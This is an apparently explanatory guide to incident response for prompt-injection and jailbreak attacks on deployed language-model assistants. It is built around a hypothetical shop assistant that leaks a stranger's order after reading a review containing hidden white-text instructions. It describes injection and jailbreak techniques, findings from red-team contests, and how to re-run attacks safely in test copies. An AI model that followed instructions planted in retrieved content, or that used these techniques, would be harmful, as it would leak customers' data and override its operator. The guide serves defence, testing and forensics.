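# Responding to prompt-injection and jailbreak attacks on deployed language models

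## The endpoint, the attacks on it and the terms responders use

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies build such models into customer support, search, email and programming tools. A model is in production when it serves real users and works with real data and tools. An application or its users send requests to the model's endpoint, which is a network address. A guardrail is any control meant to stop unwanted input, output or action. Guardrails include the model's own trained refusals, filters on incoming and outgoing text, and limits on what the model's tools may do.

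People attack deployed language models mostly through text. An attacker types a message, or leaves one on a web page that the model will read, and the text gets the model to do something its operator forbade. Handling these attacks falls to incident response, the branch of computer security that finds attacks, limits the damage and restores service. Responders developed their practices for malware and stolen passwords, and only some of these practices apply to language models.

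### One request, from the keyboard to the answer

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that can look up orders, issue refunds and read product reviews. A signed-in customer asks it whether a certain kettle is noisy.

The question arrives at the shop's endpoint, where an input filter checks it. These filters are often language models instructed or trained to classify text as harmful or not. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the filters can also be attacked, and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

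If the question passes, the application builds the rendered prompt, which is the full text the model will receive. The customer's words may be a small part of it. The application puts the system prompt before them. This contains the operator's standing instructions, which here are to be polite and to discuss only the signed-in customer's own orders. The application also adds the earlier conversation and, because the question concerns a product, searches the reviews and pastes in the best matches, a step that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Strangers wrote these reviews, and nothing has checked them unless the shop also runs its input filter on reviews.

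The model's output may include a tool call, which is a structured request for the application to run a function, such as fetching an order by its number. The application runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This loop can repeat several times before the model gives a final answer. The answer then passes through an output filter to the customer's screen.

| Point on the path | Guardrail that can act there | Record the application can keep |
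|---|---|---|
| User input | Sign-in, rate limits, input filter | The message as it arrived and the filter's verdict |
| Building the rendered prompt | Limits on which documents the search may return, a filter on retrieved text | The full rendered prompt and the source of each retrieved passage |
| Model | Trained refusals, instructions in the system prompt | The model's version and its raw output |
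| Tool calls | Permissions on each tool, human approval of costly actions | Each call, its arguments and its result |
| Output filter | The filter itself | The answer before and after filtering |
| Delivery | Rules on displaying links, images and code | What reached the customer |

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends keeping records at the input, processing and output stages in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). These records are far more useful when they share an identifier. The linked record of every step taken to answer one request is called a trace, and without one a responder has to match up half a dozen separate logs by timestamp. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, also recommends logging configuration changes that aren't tied to a single request, such as a new plugin or a different filter policy.

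### What attackers send

The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the strangers' reviews as one sequence of text. The way a language model works does not guarantee that it will follow the shop's instructions and treat the rest only as data. NIST attributes indirect prompt injection to this merging of data and instructions. Developers can wrap untrusted passages in tags, or train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions over other text, but NIST judges that current measures do not fully protect against every technique.

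A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce output its safety rules forbid. For example, a customer might ask an assistant that is not allowed to insult anyone to play a foul-mouthed parrot, then ask the parrot for its opinion of a rival shop. The jailbreak succeeds if the assistant insults the shop in character. NIST lists this sort of role-play among manual techniques, along with unusual encodings and translation into less common languages.

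Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. It is direct if the user types it. For example, a customer tells a shop's assistant to ignore the shop's instructions and write a poem about tea, and it does. It is indirect if it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. Someone reviewing a kettle might add a line telling any AI assistant to end its answers with the word "marmalade", and the assistant's answer to the next shopper who asks about kettles would end with that word.

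Writers distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections in different ways. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection, and they also count data theft and the misuse of tools as injection. The Coalition for Secure AI lists jailbreaking and injection as separate kinds of incident. NIST's classification is probably the most useful for responders because it is based on who the attacker is. In a jailbreak or direct injection, the attacker is the user, so the account that sent the message is the place to look. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and the user is often the person harmed. Suspending that user's account would punish the victim and leave the injected text in place.

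The payload of any attack is its exact content, including hidden characters and attachments. The harm a payload can do depends on the system that receives it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An agent here is a model running in the tool-calling loop described above. The tea poem wastes a little computing time, but similar wording aimed at the refund tool could cost the shop money.

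### Attempt, bypass and incident

An attempt is an attack that someone sent, whether or not it worked. A bypass is an attempt that got past at least one guardrail, and the term means little unless the speaker says which one. If the input filter lets the customer's parrot request through but the model refuses it, the customer has bypassed only the filter. The shop still has to fix the filter, even though the assistant produced no insult.

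"Incident" is an older and wider term. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence. It takes its definition of an incident from US federal law, which covers any occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. The definition also covers any occurrence that breaks, or is about to break, the law or a security policy. An answer about the kettle that includes a stranger's delivery address is an incident.

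Read strictly, the part about policy would turn many failed attempts into incidents, since trying to jailbreak a shop's assistant usually breaks the shop's terms of acceptable use. Nelson and colleagues let each organisation set its own criteria and declare an incident when adverse events meet them. Few shops would declare one over a poem about tea, even though the poem bypassed the system prompt. An incident can also happen without an attack. A fault in the order tool might show a customer someone else's address after an innocent question, which would be a data breach.

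### Why a bypass leaves so little behind

Security teams tend to discover intrusions through anomalies, such as an unfamiliar program or a sign-in from the wrong country. Prompt-injection and jailbreak attacks may leave no such signs. In *When the Playbook Breaks*, Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attacker who manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data. They write that on the network this is "just another API call with a 200 response code", which is the code a web server returns when a request succeeds.

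The shop's other security tools and logs would not reveal the attack either. Its antivirus software has no file to flag. The sign-in log shows a genuine customer with the right password, and the order database has logged one more lookup by the assistant's account, which makes lookups all day. The evidence is in the wording of the prompt and the answer. If the application kept neither, that evidence is gone, and the shop cannot count on reproducing it because a model may answer the same prompt differently next time.

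Matching known patterns works less well here than it does for malware, because an attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways. Meghnagi and colleagues propose also monitoring behaviour, for instance for a burst of refusals followed by requests that succeed, which is a typical sign of a user working out a jailbreak. That signal is unlikely to help with an indirect injection, because the customer who triggers the injection may ask only one ordinary question.

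The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man notes that AI incidents can look like normal ones. An assistant that starts uploading files to a strange address, for example, may well trigger the same network alarms as any other program. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) mentions a relatively low number of recorded incidents, but the shortage of traces is a reason for caution about that number, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed.

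### The response cycle, and who can act

The usual guide to incident response is NIST's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues. Its 2012 predecessor had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and usually over in a day or two. Revision 3 instead uses the six functions of NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the ongoing work of setting policy, understanding the organisation's risks and maintaining safeguards before an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, in which the team finds and analyses the attack, contains it, removes its cause and restores what it damaged. Containment means stopping the harm from continuing before anyone has fixed the cause. Teams apply lessons to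 all six functions as soon as they learn them, without waiting for a final review. The guide omits detailed procedures because Nelson and colleagues judged that these change too often, and vary too much between technologies, to set down in a fixed document.

Who responds to an attack depends on who runs each part of the system. A shop like this one would normally rent its model from an outside provider, so there are two endpoints. Customers send requests to the shop's endpoint, and the shop's application sends the rendered prompt to the provider's. The Coalition for Secure AI makes the provider responsible for the model's robustness and safety training, the infrastructure that runs the model, and a standard set of guardrails. The deployer, which the coalition calls the "consumer", is responsible for the prompt and everything that goes into it, filtering in the application, compliance monitoring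 and incident detection. If the shop bought its assistant ready-made, the firm that developed the agent also counts as a provider, and a third party takes part in the response.

The shop can rewrite the system prompt, delete a review, withdraw the refund tool or close its own endpoint. It cannot retrain the model, and it may know the provider's filters only by their effects. The provider receives the text of every prompt but has no obvious way to tell that an order number in it belongs to the wrong customer. But it may detect an attack sooner than any single client because it can compare events across all of them, as Nelson and colleagues observe of service providers in general. Nelson and colleagues want the contract to settle, before an incident, how the parties share information and what the provider may do on the client's behalf, including whether it may switch off a service immediately.

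### The review with a hidden instruction

In another version of the kettle example, one of the reviews that the application retrieves contains a line of white text on a white background. Shoppers cannot see it, but the application copies text whatever its colour. The line instructs any assistant that processes the review to look up a particular order and include the details in its answer. The model issues the tool call, and the lookup succeeds because the order tool runs under the assistant's own account, which can read every order in the shop. The output filter checks for card numbers and abuse and finds neither. The customer receives two helpful sentences about noise, followed by a stranger's name, address and purchases, and sends the shop a screenshot.

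The shop's responders have only the screenshot, an approximate time and whatever the application stored. They do not yet know that a review was involved, whether the customer provoked the answer herself, or how many other people have asked about that kettle.

Responders disagree over whether anyone should ever send an attack to the assistant a second time, although doing so would be the quickest way to learn more. Meghnagi and colleagues rely primarily on reconstruction, which is working out what happened from stored records, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI includes attempts to reproduce the attack among its checks before a service returns. Anyone who allows a re-run must also say whether it may happen in production, where it could affect real orders and refunds, or only in an isolated test copy, a separate installation of the application with fake data and tools that have no real effect.

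## The case for re-running the attack, and how it is done outside production

Sending a captured attack back to a live assistant can leak another stranger's address or pay out a real refund, so many teams forbid it. They can avoid most of that risk by sending the attack to a copy of the assistant that holds only invented orders. Suppose the shop's responders have traced the leak to the review with the hidden line, deleted that review and tightened the system prompt. They cannot learn from reconstruction whether a similar review would still work, because every stored record dates from before those changes.

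### What a re-run is supposed to prove

People who want to re-run the attack in an isolated test copy argue that no one knows whether a fix works until it has been tested against the attack. The Coalition for Secure AI advises teams to try to reproduce the attack after removing the cause of the incident, alongside penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. It tells teams to test thoroughly before returning to production. It does not specify where to reproduce the attack, so a team could follow the advice in an isolated copy or on the real service while it is closed to customers.

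A short test can make a fix look sounder than it is. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) used one language model to attack another that held three secrets in its system prompt. The defences included rules against disclosure, tags around the user's input and a ranking of instructions by priority. The first 25 rounds, of ten attacks each, produced only partial leaks from these defences. In longer campaigns, every defence that relied on a model eventually leaked all three secrets, the weakest at round 39 and the strongest at round 277.

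The argument for authorised tests on the live system is that only production has the real filters, the full set of reviews and the provider's current settings. A copy that differs in any of these may pass a test that production would fail. Deep and colleagues, for example, switched off the provider's safety filters in their main experiment to isolate the other defences. An undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed its whole system prompt immediately without those filters, but took ten rounds to do so with them on. The comparison is rough because the attacking model's filters changed too, but it suggests that a test without the provider's filters can overstate how easily an attack works.

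Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells such testing. They report that the company has found live agents that, in response to a single prompt, list the tools they can call and demonstrate calling them. Swept AI has an interest in finding such flaws, but they can depend on how a particular deployment is configured, so a copy built from the design documents might not have them.

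Outsiders also try things that a small in-house team would not. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Roughly 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, and entrants got every model to break every type of rule they targeted. For breaches of confidentiality, the kind of harm in the kettle case, indirect injections succeeded in 29.8% of sessions and direct ones in 7.8%. But the contest did not test the shop's own filters. A bug-bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its products, would let similar people test them.

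The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Finding out whether a fix stops an attack takes dozens of trials, which should be run on a copy of the production system. Checking that production behaves as the copy did takes far fewer trials, and these can be run live.

### Why the same input gives different answers

One trial isn't enough because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. This variation has several causes, and a responder can control some of them.

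A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a support agent with refund tools as its running example. Given the same message, the agent may ask a question on one run, check the account on another and recommend passing the case to a human on a third. A single different token can change the outcome, because each token becomes part of the input for the next, and a tool call adds new text to the prompt. In the kettle case, the model might begin an order lookup on one run and a sentence about noise on the next, and only the lookup leaks anything.

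The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator. Fixing its starting number (the seed), the model, the prompt, the decoder settings and the numerical environment gives the same output every time. A simpler method is to set the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance because the decoder always takes the most likely token.

In practice it does not, because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, a program that computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that computes 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gets 0.1. A server processes many people's requests in a batch, and the software groups its additions differently for different batch sizes. A customer's answer can therefore change because the server is busier, even though no text passes between her request and anyone else's.

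*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) measured the effect by giving a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. That software was slower. A workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds with the faster of two versions, compared with 26 seconds with ordinary software.

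In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding caused negligible variation for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An attack that the model almost always refuses should therefore keep failing at any server load, while one that it follows about half the time is more sensitive to load. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, responses can also differ significantly with the number and version of the GPUs that run the model, so a test copy on cheaper machines is a slightly different system from the one in production.

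The model may also have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may silently put a new version behind the same model name. OpenAI offers a system_fingerprint field to help customers track such changes, and a responder who logs it has some warning that two runs may not be comparable. Finally, the prompt may have changed. If customers have added kettle reviews since the incident, the search may return different reviews, and the model may never receive the hidden line.

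Refusals vary as much as other output. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, with no jailbreak wording, to four small open models. Each request ran twenty times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model judged each response to be a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still did, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For one model, 154 requests each produced five identical answers, but the judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of those requests.

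These figures do not apply directly to a commercial assistant. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen cautions that larger ones may behave differently. Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than requests about self-harm, so an average is of little use for judging any particular attack.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict from a single trial matched the majority verdict from all twenty trials on 92.5% of requests. That may be good enough for a benchmark, but a majority verdict is the wrong measure for an incident because it counts an attack that fails on 19 runs out of 20 as refused, even though that attack would still leak an address to one shopper in twenty.

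### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. An attacker who tries it 90 times has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, without improving the attack.

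A responder can mistake a run of failed attacks for a fix. If the hidden line in the review works 5% of the time, the chance that 20 re-runs all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, even if the responder has changed nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once, the responder needs 59 re-runs, the smallest *K* for which 0.95^*K* is no more than 0.05.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the attack's success rate when all *n* trials fail. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05, which is about 14% for 20 trials. For larger *n*, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

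| Re-runs, all of them failures | Chance of this result if the attack works 5% of the time | Highest success rate still allowed at the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 299 | Less than 0.001% | 1.0% |

How far down the table a team should go depends on its traffic. If 1,000 shoppers a day ask questions that retrieve the review, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time leaks about ten addresses a day.

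The strength of the evidence that a fix worked also depends on how often the attack succeeded before it, so the team should first measure that rate on the unfixed copy. If the attack succeeded on half of those runs, a fix that did nothing would still be followed by 20 failures in a row about one time in a million. If it succeeded on one run in twenty, that would happen about a third of the time.

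Nguyen and colleagues show that repeating a request can reveal successes that a single attempt misses. They put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small open model. With one response per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any of their three scoring methods. They then generated 100 responses to each request at their software's default temperature. A judge model counted 25 of the 50 requests as successes, and a cruder keyword test counted all 50.

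The arithmetic holds only if the re-runs are independent. At temperature zero, 59 re-runs may provide little more information than one. Re-runs meant to estimate a success rate should therefore use the same temperature as production, even though this makes individual results harder to reproduce.

Attackers can also adapt between attempts. In the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that beat a defence first made, on average, 89 unsuccessful submissions against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The spread was wider than the averages, so some teams got through much sooner. But in an experiment in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an attacking model that received feedback on its failures did worse than simple repetition of its first step.

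*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers another public contest, in which successes rose roughly in line with attempts on every model. Entrants did not run out of attacks that worked. The shop's responders should therefore re-run reworded versions of the hidden line as well as the original. They should count each version separately, because an overall success rate of 5% could mean that every version works occasionally or that one in twenty works every time.

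### Scoring the trials

A person or program has to decide which trials succeeded, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the scoring method can determine the result. They tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The success rate was 96.0% under a keyword test, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model scored the answers. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one target model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

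Repeated trials make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly reports a successful attack in 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A team that treats any reported success as proof that its fix failed would then reject good fixes most of the time.

In the kettle case, the shop can use ordinary code to check whether the attack succeeded, without judging the wording. The attack succeeds if the assistant requests an order that does not belong to the signed-in customer, or if that order's details appear in the answer. Deep and colleagues scored their attacks similarly, by searching each response for the secrets and for phrases from the system prompt, so the same response always received the same score.

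Exact matching can also miss leaks. An output filter that blocks any response containing pieces of the system prompt was the only type of defence that survived all their tests. It let through no detected leaks in 15,000 attacks, which by the arithmetic above puts the rate below about 0.02% for attacks of that kind. But the filter and the scoring both relied on matching text, so a secret in an altered form could have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. Checking the tool call as well as the words is safer, because the lookup leaves a record however the model phrases its answer.

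### Building the isolated test copy

The copy should behave like production in every way that affects the attack but be unable to harm anyone. Hydari and Iqbal list the parts of an agent that can vary between runs and suggest a control for most of them. Most of the following steps come from applying their list to the shop.

The team first records and pins the exact versions of the model, the system prompt, the filters and the code that reads tool calls, along with the temperature and other decoder settings. It keeps two configurations, one that matches the assistant on the day of the attack and one that differs only by the proposed fix. If the team also upgrades the model in the second configuration, it will not know which change stopped the attack.

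The team next loads a snapshot of the reviews as they stood at the time, including the white text, and the search settings that selected them. It can then send the stored rendered prompt straight to the model, which tests only the model and whatever comes after it, or put the customer's question to the whole application and let the search find the review again. If the fix is to strip invisible text from reviews, the team needs the second method. That fix acts before the application builds the rendered prompt, so re-running the old prompt would skip the fix and make it appear not to work.

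The copy uses fake data in place of the shop's customers and orders. It must include the order named in the hidden line, under an invented customer, or the lookup will fail and the attack will seem harmless. Giving that customer an address that appears nowhere else helps, because a search for the address will then find any leak.

The team replaces the tools with stubs, which accept a call, record it and return a prepared answer without carrying out the action. The refund stub, for example, reports success but moves no money. The stub for the order tool must apply the same permissions as the real one. If it returns every order to everyone, a team that fixes the leak by limiting permissions will see no improvement, and if it refuses every request, the attack will fail for a reason that does not exist in production.

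The team then blocks the copy's network access so that a link, an image or a tool call in the model's output cannot send data out. If an outside provider hosts the model, the connection to the provider's endpoint has to stay open. The copy uses its own keys for that connection, with a spending limit and no access to production. Separate keys distinguish the test prompts from customers' requests in the logs. They also keep the shop's assistant online if the provider suspends the test account for sending attacks.

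A team that runs an open model on its own machines can also make the model's output repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that builds on the Thinking Machines work to give repeatable output at different batch sizes. This helps an engineer find out why an attack succeeded, though it doesn't help estimate the success rate. If run 31 triggers the lookup, the engineer can reproduce that run exactly, then repeat it with one part of the prompt removed at a time.

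### Trials before and after the fix

The first trials use the unfixed version. If the attack never succeeds there, its failure against the fixed version would not show that the fix works, so the team should look for differences between the copy and production before going on. Each trial starts from a fresh session, with the fake database and any stored memory reset, because text left over from one run could change the next.

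Once the team knows the success rate, it installs the fix and repeats the trials under the same conditions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer come from comparing attack success rates that are not comparable. In figures from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that repeatedly rewords a request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than an attack based on nested fiction on one model. Its rate was 50 points lower after the researchers changed how many responses each attack could generate and how the rewording search ran. A before-and-after test therefore needs the same number of tries, temperature, attack versions and scoring on both sides.

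The team also sends ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass every test so far. The best ones are harmless but resemble the attack. A shopper might ask about a kettle and her own order in the same message, or an honest review might contain the words "order" and "look up". The team runs these requests on both versions, since the old assistant will have failed some too. If the fix is a filter that discards suspicious reviews, the team should count how many honest reviews it discards.

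After the fix goes live, the trials become a regression test, which engineers repeat after every later change to make sure an old fault has not returned. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that these suites tend to rely on a prompt at temperature zero always producing the same output, which batching can prevent. A test that compares new answers word for word with stored ones will raise alarms over harmless changes. It is better for the shop to run a set number of trials and check for forbidden lookups. The test should also run on a schedule, since the provider may change the model without telling anyone.

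### What a hosted model leaves out of the copy

The shop can copy nearly everything it owns but not a model it rents, because the provider holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), runs its own filters, and decides which machines handle each request and in what batches. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed usually cannot remove the resulting variation in a managed service, though a company that hosts its own model may be able to control some of it.

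The copy therefore sends its prompts to the same provider as production, and the team should check that both accounts have the same filter settings. The provider may still have withdrawn or altered the version that answered the customer. The current version is the right one for checking a fix, because customers will use it. But a re-run on a different version is weak evidence of what caused the original leak, and the stored output is better.

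Replacing the rented model with an open one would isolate the copy completely, but the results might not apply to production. When Nguyen and colleagues tried persuasive rewordings of 50 requests on three open models, their judge model counted 50 successes on one, 18 on another and 11 on the third. An open model is useful for checking that the stubs and the scoring work. To test the fix, the shop needs the rented model or a provider willing to run the trials for it.

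### Conditions for a test on the live system

Production may still differ from the copy in some way that nobody has noticed. For example, an engineer may have installed the fix on only three of four servers. A live test can find such a difference, but the case for allowing one depends on limits on what the test can do.

The first is written permission that states who may run the test, which systems they may touch, and the exact inputs and hours. It should come from the shop and, where the contract requires it, from the model's provider, because the provider will otherwise see what looks like an unexplained attack by a customer. In a bug-bounty programme, the published rules give outsiders this permission, so a shop that wants reports about its assistant has to state whether prompt injection is in scope and which data researchers must not touch.

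Testers also mark their traffic, for instance with a dedicated account or a tag in the request log, so that staff on duty can tell the test from a real attack and analysts can leave it out of their counts. Marking also lets them keep the test out of training data, because user input may end up in a later model's training set, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. The tag must not appear in the rendered prompt or be visible to the filters, because a system that can detect a test may treat it differently from an attack.

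The testers use dummy accounts for both the attacker and the victim. For the kettle case, they create a hidden product with one review, a customer who asks about the product, and a second customer with an invented order. No real shopper can retrieve the review, and the only order it mentions is the invented one.

The payload should be a harmless substitute for the original. One option is an instruction to add a meaningless word to the answer, which shows whether text in a review can still steer the assistant. But a model might follow that instruction and still refuse to look up someone's order, or a filter might block only one of the two requests. A closer substitute keeps the form of the original request but targets the dummy order. It is more informative because it tests the permission that failed, but it is riskier if the testers get the order number wrong, so they should try it in the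 copy first.

Before they begin, the testers agree on a stop procedure. One named person watches the trace and can disable the test account or the order tool at once. The test ends after a fixed number of tries, or sooner if there is any sign of a real customer's data or an unexpected tool call. The number of tries will usually be small, and five clean runs in production cannot show that an attack is rare; they can only support the results of trials already run in the copy. Afterwards the testers delete the review, the dummy order and anything the assistant has stored in memory, and check that a search for the hidden product finds nothing.

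## Capturing the exact request without losing or spreading it

If a team isn't allowed to resend an attack to the live assistant, it has to rely on what the application stored when the attack arrived. Even re-running the attack in an isolated test copy requires the original input. In the kettle case, the customer's screenshot shows neither the review with the hidden line nor the order lookup.

### What counts as an exact copy

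An exact copy of a request has the same bytes as the original. Texts that look identical on a screen can have different bytes. For example, the Latin letter "a" takes one byte in UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, while the Cyrillic letter that looks the same takes two. Some characters are invisible. An attacker might swap one letter in a word so that a filter searching for that word misses it. A responder who retyped the message from a screenshot would put the ordinary letter back and lose the change that got the message past the filter.

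Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, use the term "perception gap" for cases where software tools, human examiners and models perceive the same evidence differently. The white text in the kettle review is one example. Text in an image is another, because a person can read it but a text-only model cannot. The team should therefore keep both the original of each file or page and the text the application extracted from it.

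The record needs to include the whole conversation, with any attachments in their original format. Logging software often cuts long entries at a fixed length, which can truncate a rendered prompt containing several reviews. Summaries are worse because their writers leave out whatever they think doesn't matter. A jailbreak can also build up over many messages, so that the last one looks harmless by itself.

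### What each field is for

The table below compares the fields of a usable record with the attributes that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends capturing from AI workflows.

| Field | What a responder learns from it | Nearest attribute in the Coalition for Secure AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| User's message and attachments | What the user sent | prompt_text, which could mean this or the rendered prompt |
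| Rendered prompt, including history | What text the model received | prompt_text, with the same doubt |
| System-prompt version | Which instructions were in force | None |
| Model version and sampling settings | Which model answered, and how much chance affected the answer | model_name/version, without the settings |
| Retrieved documents as they then stood | Where injected text came from | retrieved_docs, which tracks the documents fetched |
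| Memory | Whether text from an earlier session played a part | None |
| Tool calls, arguments and results | What the assistant did and what data came back | tool_calls |
| Guardrail versions, scores and decisions | Which controls examined the attack, and with what result | None |
| Raw and delivered output | What the model wrote and what the user saw | completion_text, with no separate delivered version |
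| Identity | Who sent the request, and whose permissions the tools used | identity |
| Time | The order of events | timestamp |
| Trace identifier | Which records belong to the same request | trace_id/session_id |

The coalition presents its attribute list as a selection, and other parts of its framework fill some of the gaps. Its preparation advice includes keeping versions of the system prompt and configuration, and its forensic advice covers the system prompt, parameters and raw output. But a log built from the attribute list alone would have no field for the system prompt, sampling settings, memory or guardrail decisions.

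The list also has four attributes that the table leaves out: token usage, response time, a confidence score and measures of drift in the model's inputs and outputs. These are mainly useful for detecting attacks. Token usage can also reveal an incomplete record, because a stored prompt with far fewer tokens than the model processed is missing part of the input.

The rendered prompt is the most valuable field, but the shop also needs separate fields for its parts. An attacker may have formatted a review to look like the shop's own instructions, and only a separate record of the sources shows who wrote which passage. The shop also has to save the text that the search returned, not just each document's address or number, because the author can edit the page after the attack.

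If an assistant keeps notes between sessions, its memory matters because an instruction added to those notes last week can affect its behavior today, even if nothing in today's messages or reviews is hostile.

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man recommends recording whether a person approved each tool call and how much data came back. From the size alone, the shop could tell whether a lookup returned one order or ten thousand. The centre also suggests recording where the application used the output, because an answer harmless as plain text may run as code in a web page or a database query.

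It helps to log each guardrail's score as well as its verdict. A filter that blocks everything scoring 0.5 or more lets through an attack that scores 0.49 and one that scores 0.02. A slightly lower threshold would have stopped the first, but the second calls for a different filter. The log should also name any guardrail that never examined the text, such as an input filter that checks customers' messages but not reviews.

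### Keeping the links between records

A log can contain all of these records without showing how they connect. Applications often give retrieved passages short labels, such as "source 3", and the model's answer may cite the label. No one can later tell which document a label stood for unless the application saved a table matching labels to documents.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that table in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*. They picked 64 cases from saved runs of AI agents in a simulated bank. Each case had one value that an agent had passed to a tool, such as the account number in a transfer. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then read the logs as investigators would, to find which earlier records contained the value and which of those the agent had cited.

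In 28 cases, the question about citations could not be settled without the table, so the right answer without it was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet gave that answer in two cases and named a source in the other 26, although it had found every record containing the value. In 22 of the 26, its answer matched the full record, so a test that scored only accuracy would have counted these guesses as findings. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases, and Luna did so in 21.

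Asking a second model would not have been a reliable check, because without the table both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 of the 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no errors with or without the table, because it reported a gap wherever a link was missing.

The logs came from one artificial environment, and Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real systems lose them. A citation also shows only which source the agent named, which may not be what caused it to act. Still, the table is easy to save, and if it is lost it can't be recovered with certainty.

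### What to collect first

The team should first save whatever will disappear soonest, usually the live session. This includes the conversation and any working memory, which the application may discard when the customer closes the window. Engineers should export the session from the server. They should not ask the assistant in that session what it did, because the question would add text to the conversation and re-run the attack in production by sending the hidden line to the model again.

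The next thing to save is content that the attacker can change. For the shop, this means the review's source as stored in the database, its earlier versions and the account that posted it. A copy of the search index is also useful, because the index may still contain the old text after the attacker has edited the review. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends preserving the state of the vector database, which many applications use to find relevant passages.

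The provider's logs are the next priority because the shop does not control how long they are kept. The shop should send the provider the identifiers of the affected requests and ask for a hold on deletion. It should then save its own logs, starting with those that expire soonest. System prompts and filter rules can wait if the shop keeps every version in a code repository.

A company that runs its own model has no provider to ask for logs, and may find that its software recorded less than expected. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), which examined three popular programs for running models locally, recommends that vendors add an optional log of full prompts, responses and other key events.

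Collecting evidence can conflict with containing the attack. The coalition advises making forensic copies first, but its short-term measures for assistants with memory include resetting that memory and purging the conversation history. A team that rushed to take those measures before making copies would destroy its best evidence. If addresses are still leaking, the shop cannot wait for a full collection, but it can hide the review from the search without deleting it.

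### Showing that nobody has altered the record

The usual proof that a file has not changed is a hash, a short number that a program computes from the file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method, changing a single character produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The team computes the hash when it collects the file and can recompute it at any time to check for changes.

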